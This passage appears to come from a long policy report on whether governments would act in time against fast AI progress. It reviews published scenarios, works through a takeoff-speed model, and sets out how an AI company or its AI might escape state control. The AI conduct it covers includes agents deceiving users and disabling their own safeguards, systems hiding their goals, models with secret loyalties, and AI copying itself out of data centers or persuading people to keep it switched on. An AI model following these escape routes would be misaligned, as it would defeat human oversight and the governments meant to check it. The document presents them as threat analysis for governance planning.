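A government can also be late because it has decided that AI is best left to companies. In their research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) call this trajectory Light-Touch and consider it close to the present situation. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. They compare Light-Touch with three alternatives. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In a US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control everyone else's. In Threat of Sabotage, rival powers keep AI development slow by threatening to disrupt each other's projects.

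In the Light-Touch scenario, chief executives and boards stay in charge of the AI companies, and the government buys their products and perhaps helps with security. The companies race each other and can't protect their models against foreign intelligence services. Adversaries steal some models and companies openly release others, so terrorists and hostile states gain access to dangerous capabilities. Nobody slows down to deal with the unexpected problems that appear once AI passes human level.

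Barnett and Scher rate each trajectory on four dangers. "Lock-in" means that harmful conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

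The ratings are the judgments of two people who favor a halt. They rate a national project as better than Light-Touch only on misuse, no safer on loss of control, and worse on war and lock-in. On this view, taking charge of AI in time isn't enough if the state then uses its control to race.

Barnett and Scher call Light-Touch "untenable" because they find it hard to imagine governments staying out once AI affects national security. That is a reason to expect intervention eventually, but not necessarily before decisive capability. One advantage of Light-Touch is that it alarms China less than a national project would. It may also spread power among more companies, though they think the net effect on power is unclear. The approach could end well if, for instance, defensive technology outpaces new weapons or the US and China agree to monitor each other, but they think any good outcome would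 require alignment to be relatively easy.

On this route, the government's first problem is that it doesn't believe AI calls for more than ordinary business policy. It then lacks information too, because a state that doesn't plan to intervene has little reason to build ways to monitor AI development. Barnett and Scher list as open questions whether companies would report frightening results and how to stop a company from giving outside testers a weakened model. The government could have changed course most easily at the start, by requiring strong security and regular access while the models were still fairly harmless.

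### Everyone sees it coming

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, by contrast, everyone already accepts that AI matters. Its author, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research, presents it as the typical way he expects a catastrophe to happen, if one does. In the scenario, AI matches a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and AI companies run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. Superintelligence follows six months to three years later. At least three companies are within six months of each other, so any company that stopped would risk falling behind.

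Small failures are routine by then. AI agents regularly deceive their users and try to switch off their own safeguards, and some failures cost lives, but no single failure seems bad enough to outweigh the benefits. The incidents arrive one at a time and people get used to them, so none becomes the hoped-for warning shot, an alarming but survivable incident that moves a government to act.

The military and the companies each have roughly half the control, and neither knows exactly who is responsible for what. The United States has passed no major law on the safety of frontier AI, and the President has no "last resort war plan" for breaking the deadlock. Then the dangers of war, misuse, a corporate or national power grab, and rogue AI all become serious at about the same time. One of them turns into a catastrophe, and everyone involved can plausibly blame somebody else.

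In these scenarios, the government has plenty of information and its military believes AI is vitally important, but the government lacks clear authority and the capacity to judge what the companies tell it. The time to plan was years earlier, when officials could have decided who would take control, on what evidence, and with which people. During the crisis, they would have to make those decisions while handling many other emergencies.

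Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects something similar, which he calls a "hot mess". In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026), terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics. It bars all new models from general release. Companies keep using their best models for AI research and the government keeps using them for national security, while China starts its own secret program. Eventually, one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

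In Barak's scenario, the government reacts quickly to the attack but is still late. Its order restricts who may use new models but doesn't slow their development, so the response delay continues while the public no longer knows what the models can do. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models, and he argues in the same essay for continuing to release them widely, but his warning about panic doesn't depend on that argument. He is optimistic overall and offers the hot mess only as his best guess about how things would go wrong if they did.

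### What institutions put in their scenarios

Governments and the organizations that advise them have also written scenarios, but few are about government acting too late. RAND, an American research organization, announced eight scenarios in *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025). They focus on how centralized AGI development is and which countries gain. According to the summary reproduced by Geopolitic.ro (2025), decentralized development strengthens China and other American rivals in "Cold War 2", while centralized development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s". In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. The halt depends on the malfunction frightening everyone but leaving governments able to respond.

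RAND's crisis exercises begin with the government already involved. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a "robot insurgency" exercise in which participants play the senior members of the National Security Council. Such an exercise can show how officials make decisions once they have gathered, but not whether they would have gathered in time.

The Centre for Future Generations covers a wider range of cases, with five scenarios that vary in the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. Each has two endings. In one ending of its Big AI scenario, American companies threaten to leave the European Union unless it weakens its rules, and begin pausing their services when it refuses. The EU has the information and legal authority it needs, and it acts. But its economy depends on products made elsewhere, so even though superintelligence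 plays no part, enforcement hurts Europe more than it hurts the companies.

In June 2026 the British Government Office for Science published its own set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The five scenarios deliberately leave out any policy intervention by the UK so that departments can test their plans against them, and the office gives no likelihoods. Britain's inaction in the scenarios is therefore a baseline assumption, not a forecast of whether it would act late.

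In Take-Off, the most extreme of the five scenarios, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership, and the US government gets exclusive early access to the best systems. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. The US government has therefore gained influence, but the outcome is still terrible. An arms race with China takes priority over safety, officials dismiss a leaked memo about the leading system's behavior, and that system ends up controlling critical infrastructure while hiding its goals. Britain would be late in any case, because it can't examine the most advanced system until months after the Americans have started using it.

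Agreement among these scenarios is weaker evidence than it might seem. Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project advised the Centre for Future Generations, and Daan Juijn, one of the Centre's authors, gave feedback on both of the AI Futures Project's later scenarios. A leaked memo that officials ignore or act on too late may recur in these scenarios because it is likely to happen, or because the same few dozen people read each other's drafts.

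### Late governments and involved ones

The clearest difference should be in who holds power. In the late-government scenarios, it goes to a chief executive, to AI systems or to no one in particular. When governments get involved, officials share it, though often only a few of them. In the Arms race scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, only 200 employees and officials know about a secret American AI project. The AI Futures Project calls the extreme concentration of power in *AI 2027*'s oversight committee undesirable. Government involvement still has one advantage, because voters and courts may be able to remove officials but cannot remove an AI or the executive it secretly serves.

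Government involvement doesn't reduce secrecy much either. In Take-off, FrontierAI hides its best model from the public. In Arms race, the government hides it, and other company staff are lied to. Even cooperation between governments can lead to secrecy. In one ending of the Centre's Diplomacy scenario, the US and China agree not to release frontier models, so foreign safety institutes and university researchers can no longer test the systems they are trying to make safe.

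International rivalry is often worse when the state is involved. A private American company worries Beijing less than a military project does, which is why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war higher for a national project. In Arms race, the American project prompts China to pool its companies' computing power and steal American models, and one ending is a war over Taiwan. But only governments can sign treaties, and every scenario in which rivalry eases includes a treaty or something close to one.

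Safety work depends on what the government wants. When the President gives Elaris its rivals' computers, the share spent on alignment and control rises to 20%. The most any company had chosen for itself was 9%, at a company frightened by its own model's role in the hospital deaths. But in Britain's Take-Off and in Arms race, governments with great influence over AI companies push safety aside because they are afraid of losing.

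The main advantage governments gain by acting in time is room to correct errors. In the better ending of Diplomacy, a treaty limits how capable licensed AI may be, and member countries review the limit every year. When an excluded country tries to steal a model and blackmails two researchers into revealing technical secrets, the members suspend new licenses and tighten security before going on. In Kastner's story, the rival executives also suspect that something is wrong, and they get their audit. But by then the AI is more capable than the auditors' tools, and the government has already shut down the companies that could have built an alternative.

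## How fast could AI go from useful to decisive?

In *AI 2027*, the White House has only ten months between its first serious briefing and superintelligence because AI systems quickly become very good at improving AI. Whether a real government would get ten months or ten years depends mostly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. A simple model fitted to historical data implies that progress would be ten times faster about a year and a half after AI takes over all AI research. The model leaves out several things that could slow this feedback, and modest changes to its inputs change the estimate by years. But the feedback has already begun, since Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before.

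### How AI enlarges its own research staff

Once a model can write code, run experiments and work out what went wrong, a company can enlarge its research staff by running more copies of it. The larger staff finds better algorithms, training data and code, which make the next model more capable or reduce the computing power it needs. The company can then run more copies, or better ones, on the same chips.

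Chan and colleagues estimate that this staff could reach about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that takes a human researcher a full day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the capacity that now serves customers. Even 1% of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers.

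Better software can be used in research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. So most analyses of a fast takeoff hold the number of chips fixed and examine how much AI could improve through software alone.

AI development still depends on people. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. But in August 2026 it completed only 26% of research and development work with no more than high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

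### The returns to research effort

A larger staff doesn't guarantee faster progress, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure whether the added effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good supports twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers doesn't fully make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so progress accelerates. But *r* can't stay above 1 forever, because software eventually runs into physical and computational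 limits.

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past software progress with the number of people publishing in three subfields of AI. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of them extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with a loop that slows down and stops.

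These estimates could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly over the same years and may account for some of the progress credited to researchers, in which case *r* is lower. The estimates also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would raise *r*.

### Tenfold in about a year and a half

The model itself needs one equation from the economics of innovation:

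*dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^λ*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Software quality, here how efficiently a company can train models | Rises |
| *E* | Effective research labor | Rises in proportion to *A* once AI does all the research |
| *λ* | How strongly the pace of research responds to more labor | 1.40 |
| *b* | How quickly ideas get harder to find (Chan and colleagues write *β*) | 1.01 |
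| *r* | Returns to research effort, *λ/b* | 1.39 |
| *g* | Growth rate of software quality, *(dA/dt)/A* | Rises if *r* is above 1 |
| *g₀* | The growth rate when AI takes over all the research | 0.154 a month |
| *t* | Time since then | In months |

The values of *λ* and *b* are averages over the three subfields. The starting rate *g₀* comes from an estimate that software progress doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.154 per month).

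Dividing the equation by *A* gives *g = E^λ / A^b*. More labor raises the growth rate and better software lowers it, because the remaining ideas are harder. With *E* proportional to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A^(λ−b)*. Differentiating that, and using *λ = rb*, gives

*dg/dt = b(r − 1)g²*

The rate of change of *1/g* is *−(1/g²)(dg/dt)*, which equals *−b(r − 1)*. That is a constant, so *1/g* falls in a straight line:

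*1/g = 1/g₀ − b(r − 1)t*

Progress is ten times faster when *1/g* has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, which happens at

*t = 0.9 / [b(r − 1)g₀]*

With the values in the table, *b(r − 1)* is 0.39 and the answer is 15 months. The time software takes to double starts at 4.5 months and gets about eight days shorter every month, until it reaches two weeks. By then, progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks.

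Chan and colleagues get 17 months from the same inputs because they add up the doublings one at a time and let the first last a full 4.5 months. In the formula, progress is already accelerating during the first doubling. Fixing that doubling at 4.5 months raises the formula's answer to 17 months.

The result is very sensitive to *r*. With *b* and *g₀* unchanged, a tenfold speed-up takes about six months if *r* is 1.9, 29 months if it is 1.2, and nearly ten years if it is 1.05. The *λ* of 1.40 is also questionable. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research, but economists usually assume that *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.39, the speed-up would take 21 months.

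In the central case, software gets about 370 times better in the 15 months it takes the pace of progress to rise tenfold. That improvement would have taken a little over three years at the old pace, so total progress over the period is well short of ten times what it would have been. If the doubling time kept falling in a straight line, it would reach zero less than two months later and the growth rate would become infinite. Nobody expects that to happen, so something must slow the feedback loop before then.

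### What could slow the loop

The model accounts for diminishing returns through *b*, but it leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a fixed amount of time.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company has twenty million AI researchers and the same number of chips as before, many of the researchers may be waiting for experiments to finish. How much this slows progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. When *σ* is above 1, good researchers can get by with fewer or smaller experiments, but when it is below 1, the number of experiments limits progress however large the staff grows. In that case, a software-driven explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which is unlikely.

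*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted between staff and chips as wages rose and computing got cheaper, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. The baseline model gives a *σ* of 2.58, so an explosion looks possible. A second model counts only experiments close in size to the largest models, and these experiments become more expensive as models grow. It gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, a larger staff achieves nothing without more experiments.

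The second model is more intuitive, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no company-by-company figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Settling the matter would take evidence on whether small experiments reliably predict what works at full size. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models for some purposes, but it isn't clear how far this extends.

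*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company needs chips both to run its AI researchers and to train the models they design, so a shortage for either purpose could weaken the loop. Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research is partly like this, since an agent can often test whether a change helped, but biology is much less so.

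Tasks that only humans can do also limit the speed of research. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their usual speed and everything else takes no time, research goes at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that can't easily substitute for one another and letting the share that only humans can do shrink as AI improves. The speed-up then depends on how fast that share shrinks, and nobody has good data on that. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limit. Some research still needs humans for now. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced researchers can complete, though it takes them hours or days.

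Training runs also take time, currently three months or more. At the end of the model's tenfold speed-up, software becomes twice as good every two weeks. To keep that pace with three-month runs, each new AI model would need software about a hundred times better than the last. Companies can partly get around this by repeatedly improving an existing AI model, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level sooner.

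Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, analyzes how such delays affect growth. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. If this has a minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can't become infinite however large each step is. Infinite growth requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with an old thought experiment about AI researchers who run on the chips they design. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, chip speed would instead end up growing sixteenfold every year.

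That would still be extremely fast, so the result is less reassuring for governments than it seems. Ord thinks an explosion might begin with rising growth rates, then grow steadily at machine speed, and finally level off. The minimum generation time limits how fast growth can be in the second period, but it does little to slow the first, when a government would have to act.

He also points out that models like Chan and colleagues' mostly describe rapid gains in efficiency, in which the same chips run more and more AI researchers of the same quality. An AI company could also make its researchers smarter, so the model may understate what is possible. But even unlimited efficiency might not produce a system that is good at work that is hard to grade, and some of that work may matter for decisive capability.

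### Do physical experiments rule out the fastest takeoffs?

Luuk argues that the time experiments take limits the speed of AI takeoff, at least when takeoff depends on new physical technology. An intelligent agent can choose better hypotheses to test, but it still has to wait for each test to run, for example while a cell culture grows.

In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picks the best available hypothesis needs 902 units of time to finish its discoveries in a physical domain and 9.4 in a digital one. Most of that gap comes from the assumption that a physical test takes a hundred times as long as a digital one. Luuk also shows that an agent that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, can be at most nine times faster than one that does so 10% of the time, however hard the problem is. This limit also follows from the setup, which treats intelligence as a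 probability that can't exceed one. The simulated agent can't design a more informative experiment, avoid needing one, or run a thousand in parallel. Real laboratories could do all of these to some degree, although equipment and materials would limit them.

The argument is still sound for the takeoffs it covers, which Luuk defines as lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks. An AI that needs a new kind of factory will not take over the world in a few days. But Luuk doesn't rule out a seven-month takeoff, and seven months could easily be too short for a government to respond. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work is an exception. Most AI research is digital, and so is hacking. A system that already knew enough to do great damage wouldn't need to discover anything first.

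Physical experiments don't slow AI self-improvement much, but they may lengthen the time between superintelligence and decisive capability. If control over the world requires new weapons, drugs or materials, the AI's owner has to build and test them, and inspectors may notice the construction. If hacking and persuasion are enough, this delay disappears.

### What the companies' numbers show

The best direct measurement comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

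METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

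If METR is right about the cause, this is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu. If *σ* were zero, extra AI labor could not have sped anything up unless it also made experiments more informative or let them use less compute. But the bottleneck could still appear at higher speeds.

A doubling in the pace of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labor. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that speed-up in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter about equally, labor must speed up by roughly the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or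 four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of fast progress, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

Cotra's middle figure, two to three times, is closest to the AI research multiplier in *AI 2027*, where the leading company reaches a multiplier of three in January 2027. The step from there to ten depends on a *σ* of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her warning is useful, but one doubling is weak evidence about whether a second will follow. Ord shows that we can't tell from returns over a finite period whether growth will eventually explode.

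The index can be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph and found that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits quite well. That rate is still higher than some specialists had expected. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.

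OpenAI's data look more dramatic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published a record of its models' pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later stages of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

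This does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Loss may now have the reverse problem of overstating progress, since broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. METR has suggested, though only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

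Another LessWrong user gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. It is too early to tell, with less than a year of data since the break. The Anthropic figures are the better guide to how much AI is contributing.

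In an interview published on November 29, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article also links self-improvement to the company's faster launch schedule.

A remark in an interview is weak evidence on speed, though. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs more and more research effort just to maintain its pace. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort at Google DeepMind without speeding up progress. More frequent launches could also mean that each model improves less on the last.

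### From growth rates to months of warning

Estimating the warning window requires guessing how much progress separates full automation of AI research from decisive capability. The table below assumes the gap equals five years of software progress at the old pace. In the fast case, the model uses the highest central estimate of *r*. In the middle case, it uses the average estimate and a limit on speed. In the slow case, the frictions cancel all the gains from a larger staff.

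| Case | Assumptions | Full automation to decisive capability | Warning window if the first usable sign comes a year before full automation | Warning window if it comes six months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | *r* is 1.9 and nothing limits the pace | 7 months | 19 months | 1 month |
| Middle | *r* is 1.39 and the pace can't exceed ten times the old one | 17 months | 29 months | 11 months |
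| Slow | *r* is 1, so the pace never rises | 60 months | 72 months | 54 months |

The five-year guess makes a large difference only in the slow case. If three years of progress were enough, the slow case would shorten from 60 months to 36. The middle case would shorten by a little over two months and the fast case by almost nothing, because in both of them the last two years' worth of progress happens very quickly.

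The starting pace matters more. The 4.5-month doubling time describes software progress before AI contributed much, and Anthropic's pace has risen since. If software were already improving twice as fast when AI took over all the research, the 7, 17 and 60 months would shrink to about 4, 10 and 30. In the fast case, a government that saw its first usable sign six months after full automation would then have no time left to act. Physical bottlenecks could add time in every case if decisive capability depends on them.

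Nobody knows when full automation will come. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the length of the tasks AI can complete, and estimate that it will be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. On Todd's date, decisive capability would arrive around July 2028 in the fast case, May 2029 in the middle one and the end of 2032 in the slow one.

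METR's November 2026 assessment would then have come about a year before full automation. A government could reasonably treat it as the first usable sign, though an earlier one may have been available. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

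Suppose a government needs eighteen months to get from a first sign to a working measure. If the sign came a year before full automation, the government would act one month before decisive capability in the fast case. If the sign came six months after full automation, it would act seventeen months too late in the fast case and seven months too late in the middle one.

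## When would an AI developer be beyond a government's power to stop?

A government could most likely still defeat an AI company for some time after the company's AI became superhuman, even if the company were years ahead of everyone else. The state controls the land under the company's data centers, can cut off their power and can imprison its executives, and software alone probably couldn't overcome all of this quickly. But the government may become unwilling to act before it becomes unable to, and some kinds of harm could become permanent while the army is still intact. The estimates above put five years' worth of software progress between automated research and decisive capability. That may be too little if "decisive" means that the company could defeat the state, but too much if it means only that nobody in government would try to stop the company.

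### What the state can do to a company

In June 2026, a single US Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, led the company to switch both off for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department issued the order under export control law because the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with hacking. Anthropic complied, though it called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that an official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government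 lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added new safeguards. Fable 5 came back the next day.

So an order is enough when a company wants to stay in business. The episode is weaker evidence about a company that has decided to resist, or one that keeps its best model in-house and has no customers for the government to cut off.

The table gives rough judgments about how AI could neutralize each of the state's ordinary powers.

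| Power | What would neutralize it | Would software alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Endless litigation, hidden evidence | For a while; a judge can still issue an order |
| Police | AI that runs the company after its leaders' arrest | Partly; software can't keep officers out of the building |
| Export and procurement law | A product the government can't do without, or a company that no longer needs sales | Yes |
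| Electricity | Copies of the AI on other machines | Only if the copies find enough chips |
| Physical access to data centers | Copies elsewhere, or a force that can hold the site | Copies yes, holding the site no |
| Armed force | Control over the military's own systems, or a rival army | Only if the military already runs on AI |

A government's legal powers are the easiest to weaken, because AI can do the work of lawyers and lobbyists without any special equipment. Its physical powers are harder to weaken. A model that copied itself out of a data center would survive a raid there, but a copy spread across hacked machines would probably do far less research than one with a whole data center. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligent AI might persuade people to leave it switched on. It also quotes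 Lukas Gloor's idea that the AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose. Another state would then supply the chips and guard the building, and the first government could not cut off the electricity there.

### How a company could overpower its government

Every developer of AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI should ultimately follow. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the default is the project's governing board. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a workforce that nobody else can match. With that workforce, the board might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or achieve its goals through strategy alone. Forethought calls a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".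 A project with that advantage would be a world government in practice, and everyone else would regain power only if the project chose to give some back.

Forethought describes these examples as speculative. They require an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and doesn't depend on anyone outside the project. A company that buys its chips and power from others would struggle to meet the last condition. But escaping its own government would take far less than world domination. The company would only have to survive lawsuits, raids and power cuts until it was stronger than the government.

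*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a shorter route, in which people seize power using the army the state already has instead of building their own. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. Those people can refuse, but AI workers that replaced them might not. The main risks in the paper are AI that is openly loyal to one leader instead of the law, AI with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

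AI systems openly loyal to one person are mainly a danger from presidents and generals, since officials would notice if the army's drones took orders from a supplier. Secret loyalties and hacking would suit a company better. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains how each could work. A model with a hidden loyalty can pass it on to later models, until disloyal systems are running inside the military. A company with a strong lead in hacking could disable many military systems at once, or use them for a coup. A coup might need only a small force, because in several past coups a few battalions won by persuading the rest of the army to stay out. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but that record comes from a time when a coup needed a lot of people.

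Both methods work only if the military already depends on AI. A hacker may be able to ground a fleet of drones but can't take command of an infantry battalion. The state therefore has some control over when it becomes vulnerable, because it chooses which systems to buy and how carefully to check them.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that governments can hold back from using AI for long. She argues that police will need AI to deal with criminals who use it, just as they need cars to catch criminals in cars, and that militaries will need it to deal with each other. If one company pulls far enough ahead, neither human institutions nor rival models will be able to check its AI, and people may have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use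 it to develop weapons.

### What stands in the way

The main obstacles to a company escaping its government's control are physical. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in buildings that are too large and too hot to hide easily. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. It adds that hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise the site. The paper considers underground construction as a defense against foreign missiles, but the company's own government could shut the data center down by cutting off its electricity.

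To hold territory against an army, a company would also need machines that can fight, and those take time to make. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and at least two years in most Western countries. The present supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

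That is slow compared with software. In the fast case above, AI gets from full automation of AI research to decisive capability in seven months, and in the middle case in seventeen. In both cases, an American company that broke ground on its first robot factory on the day of full automation would still be building it when AI reached decisive capability. The company could refit a car plant in six to ten months, but people would notice. If beating the government takes a robot army, even the slow officials in the earlier example, who need eighteen months to get inspectors inside, have a fair chance of arriving before the army is built.

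There are two good replies to this. First, drones don't need purpose-built factories. The world already makes about 16 million a year, and wartime production of small attack drones began in artisan workshops and grew to more than 2 million a year. Second, Denain and Rivière assume human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build more robots. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

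But a yearly doubling would still leave industry far behind software that improves as fast as the model above implies. *The industrial explosion* similarly concludes that growth driven by robots will start later and be slower than growth driven by AI research, partly because robots take longer to make more robots than AI takes to make better AI. There is likely to be a period, perhaps of a year or more, in which a company has superhuman software but no army, and would have to persuade, hack or supply the people who do have one.

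A government could also turn to the company's competitors for help, since the top few American companies have been within months of each other. Cotra replies that a lead of a few months means much more during an intelligence explosion. When research goes ten times faster, a three-month lead is worth two and a half years of progress at the old pace. But some of the analysts Rendall and colleagues cite expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and 80,000 Hours adds that the explosion could fizzle and let others catch up. The second-best AI also only has to be good enough to read the leader's logs and find what is wrong. That may be easier than winning a contest with the best AI, though probably not if the gap is several years wide.

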